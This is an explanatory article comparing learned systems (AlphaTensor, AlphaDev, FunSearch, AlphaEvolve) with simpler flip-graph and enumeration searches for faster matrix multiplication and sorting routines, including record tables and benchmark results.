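The *flip graph* is the network of all correct schemes for a format, linked by flips and reductions. A program searches it by making random flips and taking a reduction whenever it finds one. The rank stays level for long stretches, then drops by one. The search doesn't score schemes along the way or require training a model. Kauers and Moosbauer search mod 2 because there are fewer possible lists, which makes two terms more likely to share one.

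For 2×2 matrices, they could map the part of the graph that contains the usual method. If equivalent schemes are counted as one, this part has 272 schemes and 1,183 links. Only seven of the links are reductions, and Strassen's scheme lies eight steps from the usual method. For 3×3 matrices, the graph is far too large to map. Nearly 600,000 schemes lie four flips from the usual method, and none of them allows a reduction. But more than 95% of random walks of up to ten million steps got from 27 multiplications down to 23, and a walk ten times as long takes minutes on an ordinary computer.

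No walk reached 22 multiplications. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026) reports a recent proof that 23 is the minimum mod 2, so the walks had already reached the lowest possible number. The minimum is also 23 for schemes with whole-number coefficients, since these work mod 2 as well. If fractions are allowed, the minimum is still only known to lie between 21 and 23.

### From mod 2 to ordinary numbers

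Kauers and Moosbauer tried to convert their mod 2 schemes to ordinary numbers using a method called *Hensel lifting*. The program looks for corrections to the coefficients that make the scheme correct mod 4, then mod 8, then mod 16 and so on. Each round only requires solving linear equations. After enough rounds, the program can usually read off candidate whole-number or fractional coefficients, which it checks directly. The method can't produce schemes that need the coefficient ½.

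Kauers and Moosbauer had collected over 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices and over 30,000 with 95 for 5×5. None got past the first round of conversion to ordinary numbers, which showed again how much the two number systems differ. Other schemes did convert, including some that set new records for ordinary numbers. A 5×5 scheme used 97 multiplications, down from Smirnov and Sedoglavic's 98, and 4×4×5 schemes used 62, down from AlphaTensor's 63.

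### Did the method need AlphaTensor?

For larger formats, a single walk from the usual method seldom reaches a low enough rank. Kauers and Moosbauer therefore collected 20,000 schemes of the same rank, started walks from random members of this pool until they had 20,000 schemes with one multiplication fewer, and repeated the process. Starting only from the usual method, they matched the best known rank in every format up to 5×5×5 except 5×5×5 itself. For 4×4×5 mod 2, they reduced the rank to 60, compared with AlphaTensor's 63.

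At 5×5×5 they got stuck at 97, but when they started from AlphaTensor's scheme with 96, the walk reached 95 within seconds. AlphaTensor had evidently reached a part of the graph that their walks from the usual method had missed. This is the best evidence from the episode that the learned system contributed something a random search lacked. There is broader evidence on the other side, since an unguided walk equalled AlphaTensor's most celebrated result, the 47, and equalled or beat AlphaTensor in all the other formats. AlphaTensor's own tests had not included this comparison with a simpler search, and the result was much closer than AlphaTensor's publicity would have suggested.

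A year later, a better random search settled the one remaining format. Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima changed the random walk in two ways and, starting from the usual method, reached 94 multiplications for 5×5 matrices mod 2 (*Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication*, December 2023).

The first deals with dead ends, schemes from which no sequence of flips leads to a reduction. After 5,000 steps without progress, the program makes the scheme worse on purpose by splitting a term:

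```
a⊗b⊗c + a′⊗b′⊗c′ = a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ + (a′ − a)⊗b′⊗c′
```

This *plus transition* adds one multiplication, but the first two terms on the right now share the list a, so a new flip is possible and the search is no longer stuck.

For the second change, Arai and colleagues first restricted the walk to the terms that multiply a 2×2 corner of the matrices, then to a 2×2×3 part, and so on up to the full size. On the 5×5 problem, a plain walk failed to remove any of the 125 multiplications in 100 million steps, while the restricted walk made its first reduction after about a hundred steps. The same program lowered 4×5×5 from AlphaTensor's 76 multiplications to 73, again only mod 2.

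All of this ran on a single thread of an Intel i7-8650U, a laptop processor. AlphaTensor's training alone took about a week on 64 cores of Google's machine-learning chips. Arai and colleagues do not say how long their search took, but their schedule adds up to about 600 billion steps. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂*, timed Kauers and Moosbauer's program at 4.3 million steps a second for 5×5 matrices on one core of a recent server processor. At that speed, the whole schedule would take around a day and a half.

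The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaTensor, because its network learned a dozen or more formats at once and it also searched directly in ordinary arithmetic. Still, it is hard to see why learning was needed for 5×5×5, since a search without it, run on a laptop, found a method that uses two fewer multiplications.

### Symmetric schemes

The next improvement came from a property of Strassen's scheme. Swapping the row and column numbers of the entries of C makes the tensor T look the same from all three directions. Rotating the lists of every term, so that a takes the place of b, b that of c, and c that of a, then turns any correct scheme for square matrices into another correct one. Strassen's scheme does not change under this rotation, because the product m₁ stays where it is and the other six form two groups of three that rotate among themselves. Reversing the order of all rows and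 columns exchanges the two groups. Therefore, m₁ and any one of the other six products are enough to reconstruct the whole scheme.

Moosbauer and Poole (2025), in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, searched only among schemes with such symmetries. Their program applies each flip to a whole group of terms at once, so the scheme stays symmetric and there are far fewer schemes to explore. The path also becomes much shorter. In the 2×2 case, their starting scheme has 13 terms: Strassen's m₁, six terms that cancel the unwanted cells m₁ creates, and six for the remaining cells of T. One flip of a group makes the two groups of six share two lists, and one reduction merges them, leaving the seven terms of Strassen's scheme mod 2.

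For 5×5 matrices, the program finds a scheme with 93 multiplications within a few minutes on a laptop. For 6×6, it found one with 153 in about half an hour on a machine with 160 processor cores. The previous 6×6 record was 160, which came from combining four 3×3×6 schemes with 40 multiplications each. Both new schemes also work for ordinary numbers. Every symmetric scheme that Moosbauer and Poole found could be lifted from mod 2 arithmetic to ordinary numbers, whereas many of the earlier mod 2 schemes provably cannot be. Moosbauer and Poole have no explanation for the difference.

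Symmetry can also exclude the best schemes. For 4×4 matrices, the symmetric search never got below 49 terms, although schemes without symmetry reach 47 mod 2. The result depends heavily on the starting scheme, and Moosbauer and Poole describe finding a good one as mostly trial and error. At 6×6, their program first stopped at 157 terms. They noticed that many of the 157-term schemes contained the same unusual group of six terms, and worked out by hand that this group and one further term could be replaced by three simpler terms, which brought the total to 153. At 5×5 and 6×6, human knowledge of this kind did better than AlphaTensor's learning, though Sutton expects it to be outperformed eventually.

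Neither scheme beats Strassen's exponent of 2.8074. The 6×6 scheme, with 153 multiplications, comes very close, giving 2.8075 when applied recursively. A 6×6 scheme with 152 multiplications or a 5×5 scheme with 91 would beat Strassen's exponent.

The table shows the 5×5 record after each of these results:

| Date | Result | Mod 2 | Ordinary numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Smirnov and Sedoglavic, numerical search | 98 | 98 |
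| 5 October 2022 | AlphaTensor | 96 | 98 |
| 8 October 2022 | Kauers and Moosbauer, from AlphaTensor's scheme | 95 | 98 |
| December 2022 | Kauers and Moosbauer, lifted from mod 2 | 95 | 97 |
| December 2023 | Arai and colleagues, from the usual method | 94 | 97 |
| February 2025 | Moosbauer and Poole, symmetric schemes | 93 | 93 |

In September 2026, Medley and colleagues still gave 93 as the mod 2 record, so nobody had a better scheme with whole-number coefficients either.

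### Records since 2025

A good scheme for one format is a useful starting point for formats of similar size. Kauers and Wood (2025), in *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms*, enlarged or cut down the schemes with 93 and 153 multiplications and ran new walks from the results. For example, they started with a 5×6×6 scheme that uses 130 multiplications. Adding a column to the second matrix takes another 5 × 6 = 30, which makes 160 for 5×6×7. The walk reduced this to 150, compared with the old record of 159. A second route to the same format, through 5×5×7, ended at 152. Each search took about a day on 100 processor cores, and the 13 formats they tried yielded ten new records for ordinary numbers.

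One of the three exceptions was 4×5×5. Kauers and Wood found schemes with 74 multiplications mod 2, but they could not lift any of these, or any with 75, to ordinary numbers, where they only matched the 76 that AlphaTensor set in 2022. AlphaTensor's 4×4 record of 47 multiplications mod 2 also still stands. Four years of much faster searching have produced many schemes with 47 multiplications but none with 46.

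By 2026 this kind of search had become routine. In March, Perminov released free flip graph software and reported better ranks for 79 of the 680 formats with sides from 2 to 16. He used a laptop, a 20-core workstation and some time on a university cluster. One of the improved schemes, for 4×4×10, uses 115 multiplications and has an exponent of 2.8048, just below Strassen's.

Three months later, *Meta Flip Graph Meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) improved 207 of the 680 by combining the walks with a better way of building large schemes from small ones. Nesting a 2×4×2 scheme with 14 multiplications inside a 2×3×4 scheme with 20 would normally give a 4×12×8 scheme with 20 × 14 = 280. But eight of the 20 terms form four pairs that share a list. Each pair can be treated as a single 2×4×4 matrix product, which takes 26 multiplications instead of 28, so the total falls to 272. The number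 of formats known to beat Strassen's exponent rose to 52.

Medley and colleagues, at Northeastern University in Boston, worked on making the search faster. The slow part of a walk is finding two terms with a list in common. Ordinary programs keep a lookup table for this, but such tables suit graphics processors poorly. Their program spreads the terms of a scheme over 32 parallel threads and uses an instruction built into Nvidia's chips to compare values across all the threads at once. On one Nvidia H200, it takes more than a billion steps a second for matrices up to 7×7. It lowered the 7×7 record mod 2 from 248 multiplications to 245, though nobody recorded how much computing that took. Starting from the usual method, it found a 4×4 scheme with AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications in all ten trials, after 40 seconds on average.

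Even so, speed does not make up for a poor starting point. The same chip, again starting from the usual method, averaged about 108 multiplications on the 5×5 problem after five minutes. Moosbauer and Poole's program reaches 93 in about that time on a laptop.

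## What did AlphaDev change in sorting, and was learning needed?

DeepMind next applied AlphaZero's method to sorting, which computers do trillions of times a day. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlphaDev, a system that writes very short programs one processor instruction at a time. Some of its problems are so small that an ordinary computer can check every possible solution, so it is easier to find out whether learning was needed than it was with AlphaTensor.

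### Why libraries have special routines for three to five items

Quicksort, the basis of many library sorting functions, splits a list into smaller and larger values, then keeps splitting each part the same way. A long list ends up as many pieces with only a few items each. Splitting these further would be wasteful, so libraries have special routines for three, four or five items, and sorting one long list can call them thousands of times.

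LLVM is a widely used collection of open-source programming tools. Its C++ library used to sort three items with a series of "if" statements, such as one that swapped the first two items if the second was smaller. These branches can be slow. A modern processor starts on later instructions before it has finished earlier ones, so at each branch it has to predict which way the program will go. When the items are in random order, it often predicts wrong and has to discard work.

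A *sorting network* avoids the guessing by making the same comparisons in the same order for every input. To sort A, B and C, it compares B with C, then A with C, then A with B, and each time puts the smaller number first. On the Intel-type processors that AlphaDev wrote for, each step takes four instructions. The first copies a number to a spare register, a storage slot inside the processor, and the second compares the two numbers. The other two are conditional moves, which copy a number only if the comparison had a certain result. The three steps take 12 instructions, and loading the numbers from memory and storing them again takes six more, for a total of 18.

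Sorting networks like this were the human baseline for AlphaDev. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015), Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already used them, without any learning, to sort the short pieces in quicksort and measured significant speedups.

### A game of adding instructions

AlphaDev learns by playing a one-player game called AssemblyGame. The player starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per move. The state of the game consists of the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs.

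After each move, the game compares the program's output with the correctly sorted numbers, and part of the reward depends on how well they match. Three numbers can come in only 13 orders, counting ties, so the tests cover every case and a program that passes them all must be correct. The other part of the reward penalises either the program's length or its running time.

Clearing the board in AlphaTensor's game guarantees a correct scheme, but in AssemblyGame one wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise good program. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore ruled out some pointless or illegal moves in advance. For example, the player may not make two comparisons in a row, and may read and write each memory location only once.

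The network has a transformer that processes the instructions and a smaller part that processes the registers and memory. It gives a probability for each possible next instruction, as in AlphaZero, but it makes two estimates of value, one for correctness and one for speed. Timing such short programs reliably means running them many times on several machines, and because of the speed estimate, AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Training took at most two days and used up to 16 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, with up to 512 copies of the player on TPU v4.

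### The instruction it saved

Suppose that the first step of the three-item network has already put B and C in order, so B ≤ C. The other two steps are as follows, where T is the spare register:

```
T = A
if C < A:  T = C
if C < A:  C = A
A = T               ← AlphaDev leaves this out
if T ≥ B:  A = B
if T < B:  T = B
```

At the end, A holds the smallest number, T the middle one and C the largest. The first three lines put the smaller of A and C in T and the larger in C. The fourth line copies T to A so the fifth can compute the minimum of all three numbers. But when B ≤ C, min(A, B, C) equals min(A, B), so the calculation doesn't need C.

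The copy is unnecessary in every case. If A was no larger than C, T already equals A and the copy changes nothing. If A was larger than C, T holds C, which is at least as large as B, so the next line replaces A with B anyway. With the numbers 3, 1, 2, the shorter version gives 1, 2, 3. It works only because the first step puts B and C in order. If the numbers 3, 2, 1 reached these lines with B and C still in the wrong order, the result would be 3, 2, 3.

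Mankowitz and colleagues call this the *swap move*. In networks for eight items, AlphaDev found a similar *copy move*, which replaces max(B, min(A, C, D)) with max(B, min(A, C)). The two expressions give the same result because earlier steps guarantee that D is at least min(A, C). DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), compares these moves with "move 37", a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake. The resemblance is slight, since a proof of a few lines confirms that the deleted instruction did nothing.

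### Instruction counts and times

AlphaDev worked on fixed sorts, which handle exactly three, four or five items, and variable sorts, which handle any number up to a limit. The table compares its results with the human baselines. Times are in processor clock cycles for a batch of test inputs. They are for programs from separate runs that rewarded speed, so they are not the times of the shortest programs.

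| Routine | Instructions, human | Instructions, AlphaDev | Time, human | Time, AlphaDev | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 18 | 17 | – | – | – |
| Exactly 4 | 28 | 28 | – | – | – |
| Exactly 5 | 46 | 42 | – | – | – |
| Up to 3 | 33 | 21 | 246,040 | 236,498 | −3.9% |
| Up to 4 | 66 | 37 | 294,963 | 279,339 | −5.3% |
| Up to 5 | 115 | 63 | 331,198 | 312,079 | −5.8% |

The savings in length are much larger for the variable sorts. The human version checks how many items there are and calls a separate network for that number. AlphaDev's routine for up to four items sorts the first three and, if there is a fourth, inserts it with a shorter routine that relies on the first three already being in order. This removes almost half the instructions but cuts the running time by only about 5%, because a program with branches runs only some of its instructions on any given input.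 For up to five items, Mankowitz and colleagues found that longer programs tended to be faster.

### From 70% to 1.7%

Gelmi (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, added the routines to the LLVM library on 8 April 2022, 14 months before the paper appeared. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, this was the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. They report improvements of up to 70% for five items and about 1.7% for more than 250,000. The 70% is a reduction in time, which makes the new routine more than three times as fast.

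LLVM's own benchmark shows why the gain shrinks. These are the times per item for 32-bit whole numbers on an Intel Skylake processor, in nanoseconds:

| Items in the list | Old library | With AlphaDev's routines | Saved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.86 | 2.18 | 2.68 | −55% |
| 5 | 6.79 | 1.98 | 4.81 | −71% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 | −9% |
| 256 | 25.8 | 24.7 | 1.1 | −4% |
| 1,024 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 0.9 | −3% |
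| 16,384 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 0.9 | −2% |
| 262,144 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 0.6 | −1% |

From 16 items upwards, the saving stays at roughly one nanosecond per item, because the short routines do only a small part of the sorting, at the end. The rest of the sort takes longer per item as the list grows. Each time the list doubles, quicksort needs about one more round of splitting, which adds roughly 3.6 nanoseconds per item.

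The 1.7% figure is also one of the better results for large lists. Mankowitz and colleagues tested three types of number on three processors. At 262,144 items, the results ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower, with an average gain of just under 1%.

Most of the 70% speedup comes from replacing LLVM's old branching code with sorting networks, not from the saved instruction. The instruction counts compare AlphaDev's routines with sorting networks, but the speed figures compare them with the old code. For four items, AlphaDev found nothing shorter than the ordinary network, and the routine in LLVM is that network's five compare-and-swap steps. It still takes 57–75% less time than the old code, an improvement programmers could have made with the networks they already had.

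Mankowitz and colleagues give the swap move part of the credit, and it appears once in LLVM's three-item routine and three times in its five-item one. But when the programmer zeux tested the last two steps of the three-item network on an AMD Ryzen processor, they took the same number of clock cycles with or without the extra copy (*On Nature paper about sorting algorithms*, 2023). *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) explains why this can happen. Modern processors can copy one register to another by changing which physical slot a name refers to, so the copy takes up space in the program but needs no calculation.

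Whether short-list routines help at all depends on the code around them. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, the programmer Justine (2023) translated the LLVM routines into C and put them in a simple quicksort, which sorted 255 megabytes a second on an Intel desktop processor. When she removed them and used insertion sort for the short pieces, the speed rose to 275. On the same machine, an existing Google library that sorts with vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, reached 1,155.

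AlphaDev's routines have nevertheless lasted. LLVM uses them only for numbers in ordinary ascending or descending order, and still uses branching code for everything else. According to LLVM's change log, its developers simplified the surrounding code in August 2024, undid this in September because it seemed to slow down small sorts, and restored it in October because it helped with larger ones. The final version, *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024), keeps the swap move, which also appears in the copy of the source that Code Browser displays.

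### Hashing and data decoding

DeepMind also tried AlphaDev on hashing, which turns a piece of data into a short code so that a program can find it quickly. Mankowitz and Michi report that a new routine for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes was 30% faster, and that DeepMind released it in 2023 in Abseil, Google's open-source C++ library.

Mankowitz and colleagues also used AlphaDev to write a routine for decoding numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. The format splits a number into groups of seven bits and adds an eighth bit to each to show whether another group follows. For example, 300 becomes 10101100 00000010. To decode it, a program drops the first bit of each byte and reverses the order of the groups, which gives 0000010 0101100, or 256 + 44.

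Decoders usually need one instruction to test the marker bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev uses a single instruction that adds a suitable negative number, which clears the bit and sets a flag that later instructions can use. Its routine has 27 instructions instead of 31 and takes about a third of the time. As in the comparison with LLVM's sorting code, AlphaDev's version has no branches, unlike the human one, so the extra speed cannot come only from the four missing instructions.

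On a programming-contest problem, AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions to the human program's 13, but took 12% less time. It used additions and subtractions in place of slow multiplications. This is a good reason to reward measured speed, though doing this is difficult in simpler searches because they have to test so many programs.

### The paper's comparison with random search

Unlike Fawzi and colleagues, Mankowitz and colleagues also tested a version of their system that does not learn, called AlphaDev-S. It makes random changes to a program, such as swapping two instructions or altering one, and usually keeps a change that improves a score based on correctness and length. It used the same instructions as AlphaDev and at least as much computing power and time.

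AlphaDev-S never found a correct routine for three, four or five items when it started from an empty program. It matched AlphaDev's length for all three sizes, with less computing, when it started from a correct, nearly optimal program. Mankowitz and colleagues point out that this is a substantial head start. But programmers already had the sorting networks, so anyone who wanted a shorter routine could have started from them. Flip graph searches have the same head start in matrix multiplication.

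On the variable sorts, AlphaDev found faster routines than AlphaDev-S, even when AlphaDev-S started its random search from a good program. AlphaDev also examined at most 12 million programs, compared with up to 31 trillion for AlphaDev-S. However, AlphaDev-S could not time every program, so it searched for short ones and timed them only at the end. In routines that sort up to four or five items, short programs are not reliably fast. The two systems therefore differed in their goal as well as their search method, and some of AlphaDev's advantage may come from the goal.

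Mankowitz and colleagues also ran an exhaustive search for programs that sorted three items. After more than three days, it had covered about 10³² possible programs, using rules to skip most of them, and found none that worked with fewer than 17 instructions. They considered the same check infeasible for four or more items.

### Shorter programs with other instructions

The AlphaDev paper states without qualification that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions but contains a loop, so some of them run more than once. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It makes all three comparisons, packs the results into a single number and looks up where each item belongs in a 24-entry table. This requires instructions that AlphaDev was not allowed to use. Ullrich and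 Hack later confirmed that 17 is the minimum for programs limited to the simple copies, comparisons and conditional moves that they presume DeepMind searched.

Neri also wrote a plain C++ version, so straightforward that he thinks someone had very likely written it before. Compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine, yet AlphaDev's took 6–29% longer in his tests. In tests by Ullrich and Hack, AlphaDev's routine on its own was slightly faster than Neri's best, but it was slower inside quicksort and mergesort. Differences this small depend on the processor, the compiler and the surrounding program.

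The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos reported that the language model GPT-4 had found the same saving as AlphaDev. This is weaker evidence than a systematic search, because it is much easier to notice that one line of a short program is unnecessary than to write the program from scratch.

### Enumeration on a notebook computer

Ullrich and Hack provide the best test of whether learning was needed, since their search program also starts from nothing. It builds programs one instruction at a time and tracks what each partial program does to every order of the input. Three different numbers can be ordered in six ways. After the step that sorts B and C, only three arrangements remain, and a finished program leaves one. The search gives priority to partial programs with few arrangements left. It discards any that have lost one of the numbers, and keeps only one of any group that behave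 identically.

In its fastest setting, the search also discards a partial program if it leaves more arrangements than the best program that is one instruction shorter. This can throw away good solutions but saves an enormous amount of time. Ullrich and Hack ran it on a notebook computer and compared the times with those that DeepMind reported:

| Method | Starting point | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items |
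|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | nothing | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 17.5 hours |
| AlphaDev-S | nearly optimal program | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 6 hours |
| Ullrich and Hack | nothing | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

The results for five items differ slightly. Ullrich and Hack report a length of about 33 instructions without loading and storing, which would make 43 in total, one more than AlphaDev's shortest program. DeepMind also used a 43-instruction version in LLVM because it gave more efficient C++ code.

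For four items, they turned off the risky shortcut and spent two weeks ruling out every shorter program. AlphaDev had failed to shorten the human network because no shorter program exists with those instructions. For three items, they found all 5,602 of the shortest programs and timed them. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds in their test and the slowest 10.9. AlphaDev's took 6.7, ranking about 1,500th, and an ordinary handwritten C++ version took 6.6. Mankowitz and colleagues had found that shorter branchless programs are generally faster, but these programs differed in speed by almost a factor of two despite being the same length.

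Some of the 5,602 programs in this list must fail when the input contains ties. Ullrich and Hack tested only numbers that are all different, and argued that ties could not matter. But if the "≥" in AlphaDev's shortened routine becomes ">", the program still sorts every order of three different numbers, while turning 3, 1, 1 into 3, 1, 3. The proofs that no shorter program exists still hold, since a program that sorts every input also sorts those without ties.

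Using different instructions brought a bigger improvement than any of this. Some processors' vector instructions compute a minimum or maximum directly, so a compare-and-swap step takes three instructions instead of four. With these, Ullrich and Hack's search found routines that took 21–28% less time than their best ones with conditional moves. *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev*, from the company mimicry, describes another approach with vector instructions, a nine-instruction routine for sorting three items that takes 13–41% less time on most of the processors tested. AlphaDev could not have found either kind of routine because its moves did not include these instructions.

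Learning was therefore unnecessary for AlphaDev's best-known routines, but the search still needed some form of guidance. Ullrich and Hack also tried several general-purpose methods, including logic solvers, planning programs and an existing random search tool. A few solved the three-item problem, but none solved the four-item problem, even with a week on a much larger computer. Their own search succeeded because they worked out by hand which partial programs were promising. AlphaDev learned this from its own games, though it also had some handwritten rules.

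AlphaDev's learned guidance also scaled better to larger problems. For three items, AlphaDev examined about 400,000 programs and the enumeration 7,000, but for five items both examined about six million. Ullrich and Hack expect exhaustive testing to become impractical from about six items. A modified AlphaDev, which also learned from correct but imperfect programs, saved three instructions for six items, two for seven and one for eight.

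## How does AlphaEvolve work, and what does it share with the game-playing programs?

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each learned from scratch to play a game that DeepMind's researchers had designed for one kind of problem. FunSearch, which DeepMind published in December 2023, instead takes a language model that can already write code and repeatedly prompts it to improve one short function. It needs no game and no training of its own. AlphaEvolve extends this method to whole programs.

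### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) tested FunSearch on the cap set problem. Scientific American introduced the problem through the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, with three options for each. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. You can lay out at most 20 cards without any three forming a set.

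Mathematicians ask the same question for n features. If each feature's three options are numbered 0, 1 and 2, each card is a list of n numbers, and three different cards form a set exactly when the total in every position is a multiple of 3. The exact answer is known only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496.

The researchers wrote a simple program that goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a set, so the resulting collection is valid whatever the priorities are. FunSearch rewrites only the function that calculates the priorities, which at first gives every card the same value. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, with the better one second, and the heading of a third for the model to write. An evaluator runs the new function, counts the cards in the collection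 and stores the function if it worked.

For n = 8, this produced a collection of 512 cards. The experiments used around a million samples from the model, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that only four of 140 runs reached 512.

People can read the results because they are short programs. For large n, the largest collection grows roughly like Cⁿ for some C, and FunSearch raised the best lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184 by solving a related problem with 12 positions. The researchers noticed that the winning function treated these positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the positions within a group left the solution unchanged. They then searched only for solutions with this kind of symmetry, as Moosbauer and Poole later did for matrix multiplication, and raised the bound to 2.2202, which is still far from the best upper bound of 2.756.

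### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on the new system, compare it with FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | one Python function of up to 10–20 lines | whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to test a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many machines at once |
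| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Language model | small; larger ones did not help | the best available; better ones do help |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, scores and background material |
| Scores | one | several at once |

The user starts by supplying a working program and an evaluator. Comments in the program mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. These parts can be crude at first, such as a function that always returns the same number, but the program has to run. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, a plain-language description or unfinished code is not enough.

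AlphaEvolve then picks one program from its database to improve and a few others as inspiration. It puts them in a prompt with their scores, some instructions and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers. It can change the wording of the prompt at random to get more varied replies. The language model can also write some of the instructions, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database.

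Two of Google's Gemini models write the replies. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces most of the ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produces better ones. A reply is usually a set of edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to replace it. In an example from the white paper, the task is to improve a program that learns to recognise images. The prompt shows one version with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%, and the model's edits double the number of blocks in the neural network and change how it trains.

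AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the new program. The evaluator starts with quick tests, and only programs that do well on them go on to harder ones. Since AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of candidates, it can spend about 100 hours of computing time on a single one, spread over many machines.

Promising programs go into the database, which also has to preserve variety. If it kept only the best program, the model would soon be making small changes to a single design. To avoid this, FunSearch evolves several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it deletes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. AlphaEvolve combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs by their features and keeps the best of each type. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives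 length and complexity as examples of such features.

Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improves results even when only one measure matters. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work in different ways, which gives the model a wider variety of approaches to combine.

### Two rounds with five circles

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains the cycle with an evolved function that proposes the centres of circles and an evaluator that computes their radius. Suppose the task is to fit five equal circles, as large as possible, into a square of side 1. The evaluator computes the distance from each centre to the nearest side and half the distance between each pair of centres. The score is the smallest of these numbers, which is the largest radius that fits.

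Two rounds might go like this:

```
Start     five centres in a row, 0.2 apart                      score 0.100

Round 1   d = 0.25
          centres: (d, d), (d, 1−d), (1−d, d), (1−d, 1−d),
                   (0.5, 0.5)                                   score 0.177

Round 2   the same centres, but try d = 0, 0.001, …, 0.5
          and keep the best                                     score 0.207
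```

In the first round, the prompt contains the starting program and its score of 0.100. One reply arranges the circles in two rows and scores 0.167. Another puts four circles near the corners and one in the middle, and scores 0.177. Both programs go into the database. The second program's score is limited because the middle circle is too close to its neighbours.

The prompt for the second round contains both programs and an instruction to improve the better one. The model keeps the arrangement but replaces the fixed distance d with a loop that tries about 500 values. The best is d = 0.207, where the other circles touch both the sides and the middle circle. The largest possible radius is (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.2071, so the only remaining shortfall comes from rounding d.

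### Why evolve a program that searches

The edit in the second round turned a program that contained an answer into one that searches for it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) call this *search mode* in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They used it whenever they wanted the best possible object and did not need to understand how the program found it.

The main reason is that generating a reply from a language model takes far more time and computation than testing an arrangement of circles. A system that gets one arrangement from each reply will therefore test far fewer than an ordinary search program would. In search mode, each reply is a search program. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, in which it may try millions of arrangements, and scores it by the best one it finds.

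Each new program also receives the best object found so far and tries to improve it. Early in a run, this favours programs that make large changes, and later, programs that make fine adjustments. The final object often comes from a chain of different programs, and perhaps none of them could have found it alone.

Evolving a program that constructs the answer directly can narrow the search. Regular objects often have short descriptions, so a search among short programs can skip a huge number of irregular candidates. One of FunSearch's solutions, for example, is a list of more than 200,000 vectors generated by a program only a few lines long. Such a program may also work for other sizes of the problem, and people may be able to see from it why it works. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits highly symmetric solutions and that search programs suit the rest.

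### Compared with AlphaTensor

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls AlphaTensor a "specialist" and AlphaEvolve a "generalist". They differ in almost every part of the method:

| | AlphaTensor | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns from the problem | which moves to try, and how many more a position needs | nothing that changes its models |
| When its models learn | during about a week of games | before the search, in Gemini's general training |
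| What it searches | sequences of moves, each adding one term to a scheme | programs, which may themselves search for the answer |
| What guides the search | a network's estimates for unfinished games | scores of finished programs, shown in the prompt |
| What people supply for a new kind of problem | a game and a network that suits it | a working program, an evaluator and usually advice |
| What correctness rests on | the array reaching exactly zero | the evaluator |

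AlphaZero and AlphaTensor alternate between search and training, but AlphaEvolve leaves out the training. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve makes its discoveries without training on the target problem, whereas TTT-Discover adjusts its model during the search. The Gemini models are unchanged after thousands of attempts, and only the database and the examples it supplies for the prompts improve.

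AlphaEvolve also differs from AlphaZero in having no tree search and no network that judges unfinished work. It shares a more general approach with the earlier systems: each tries many candidates, scores them with a program, and uses a trained model to choose what to try next based on earlier results. Novikov and colleagues mention training future models on AlphaEvolve's results only as a natural next step. A later system, *Dream-RSI* (2026), does improve between searches by rewriting the code that decides which attempts to develop further, while its models stay fixed.

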